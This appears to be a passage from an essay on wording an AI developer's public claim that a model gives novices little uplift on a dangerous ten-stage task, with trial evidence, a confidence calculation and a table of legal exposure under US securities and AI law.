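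> As of 1 December 2026, we believe, with about 90% confidence, that this model with its current safeguards raises a novice's chance of completing our ten-stage task by less than five percentage points. We would call the model dangerous if the increase reached five points. In 20 attempts on its own, the model never got past stage three. In our trial, 100 novices used the model and 100 worked without it, and none completed the task. Two outside experts reviewed the results and agreed with us. Our main doubt is whether people with more time and stronger motives would do better. We will withdraw this conclusion within 14 days if the model gets past stage five in any test, or if a new trial finds an increase of five points or more.

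The 90% figure is cautious. If the model enabled 5% of novices to finish, the chance that none of 100 would finish would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer's remaining doubt is about whether volunteers in a trial behave like real attackers.

Each change affects the developer's legal exposure, often in both directions.

| Change | How it lowers exposure | How it raises exposure |
|---|---|---|
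| Threshold of five points | Nobody can reasonably read the sentence as a promise of no risk | A court can measure the claim, as it did with "Level 4" in the Cruise case |
| "We believe" and 90% | The sentence is clearly an opinion, so being wrong does not make it false | A memo that puts the confidence at 50% would show that it was insincere |
| Grounds | They help to show a reasonable basis for the conclusion | Each number and the experts' agreement are facts that could be false |
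| Date | A court is less likely to judge the claim by later discoveries | Leaving it online after learning of contrary evidence looks worse |
| Finding that would overturn it | Readers know that the conclusion is provisional | Failing to withdraw it on time breaks a public promise |

For an honest developer, the rewrite adds little risk under SB 53 or Rule 10b-5, and the trial gives the developer better evidence to show the FTC if asked. But if the paragraph appeared in a registration statement, the company could be liable under Section 11 for an innocent but material error about the experts' views. A dishonest developer would face far more risk with the second paragraph, though the first wouldn't fully protect it either.

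A developer that has not run the trial can't honestly use the second paragraph. It could still improve on the first by writing: "As of 1 December 2026, we do not know whether this model raises a novice's chance of completing our ten-stage task by five percentage points or more. We have tested it only on its own, in 20 attempts. Until we have run a trial with novices, we will apply the safeguards we use for dangerous models." Readers can then check whether the safeguards are in place and whether the trial ever happens, even though the developer has given no verdict on the risk.
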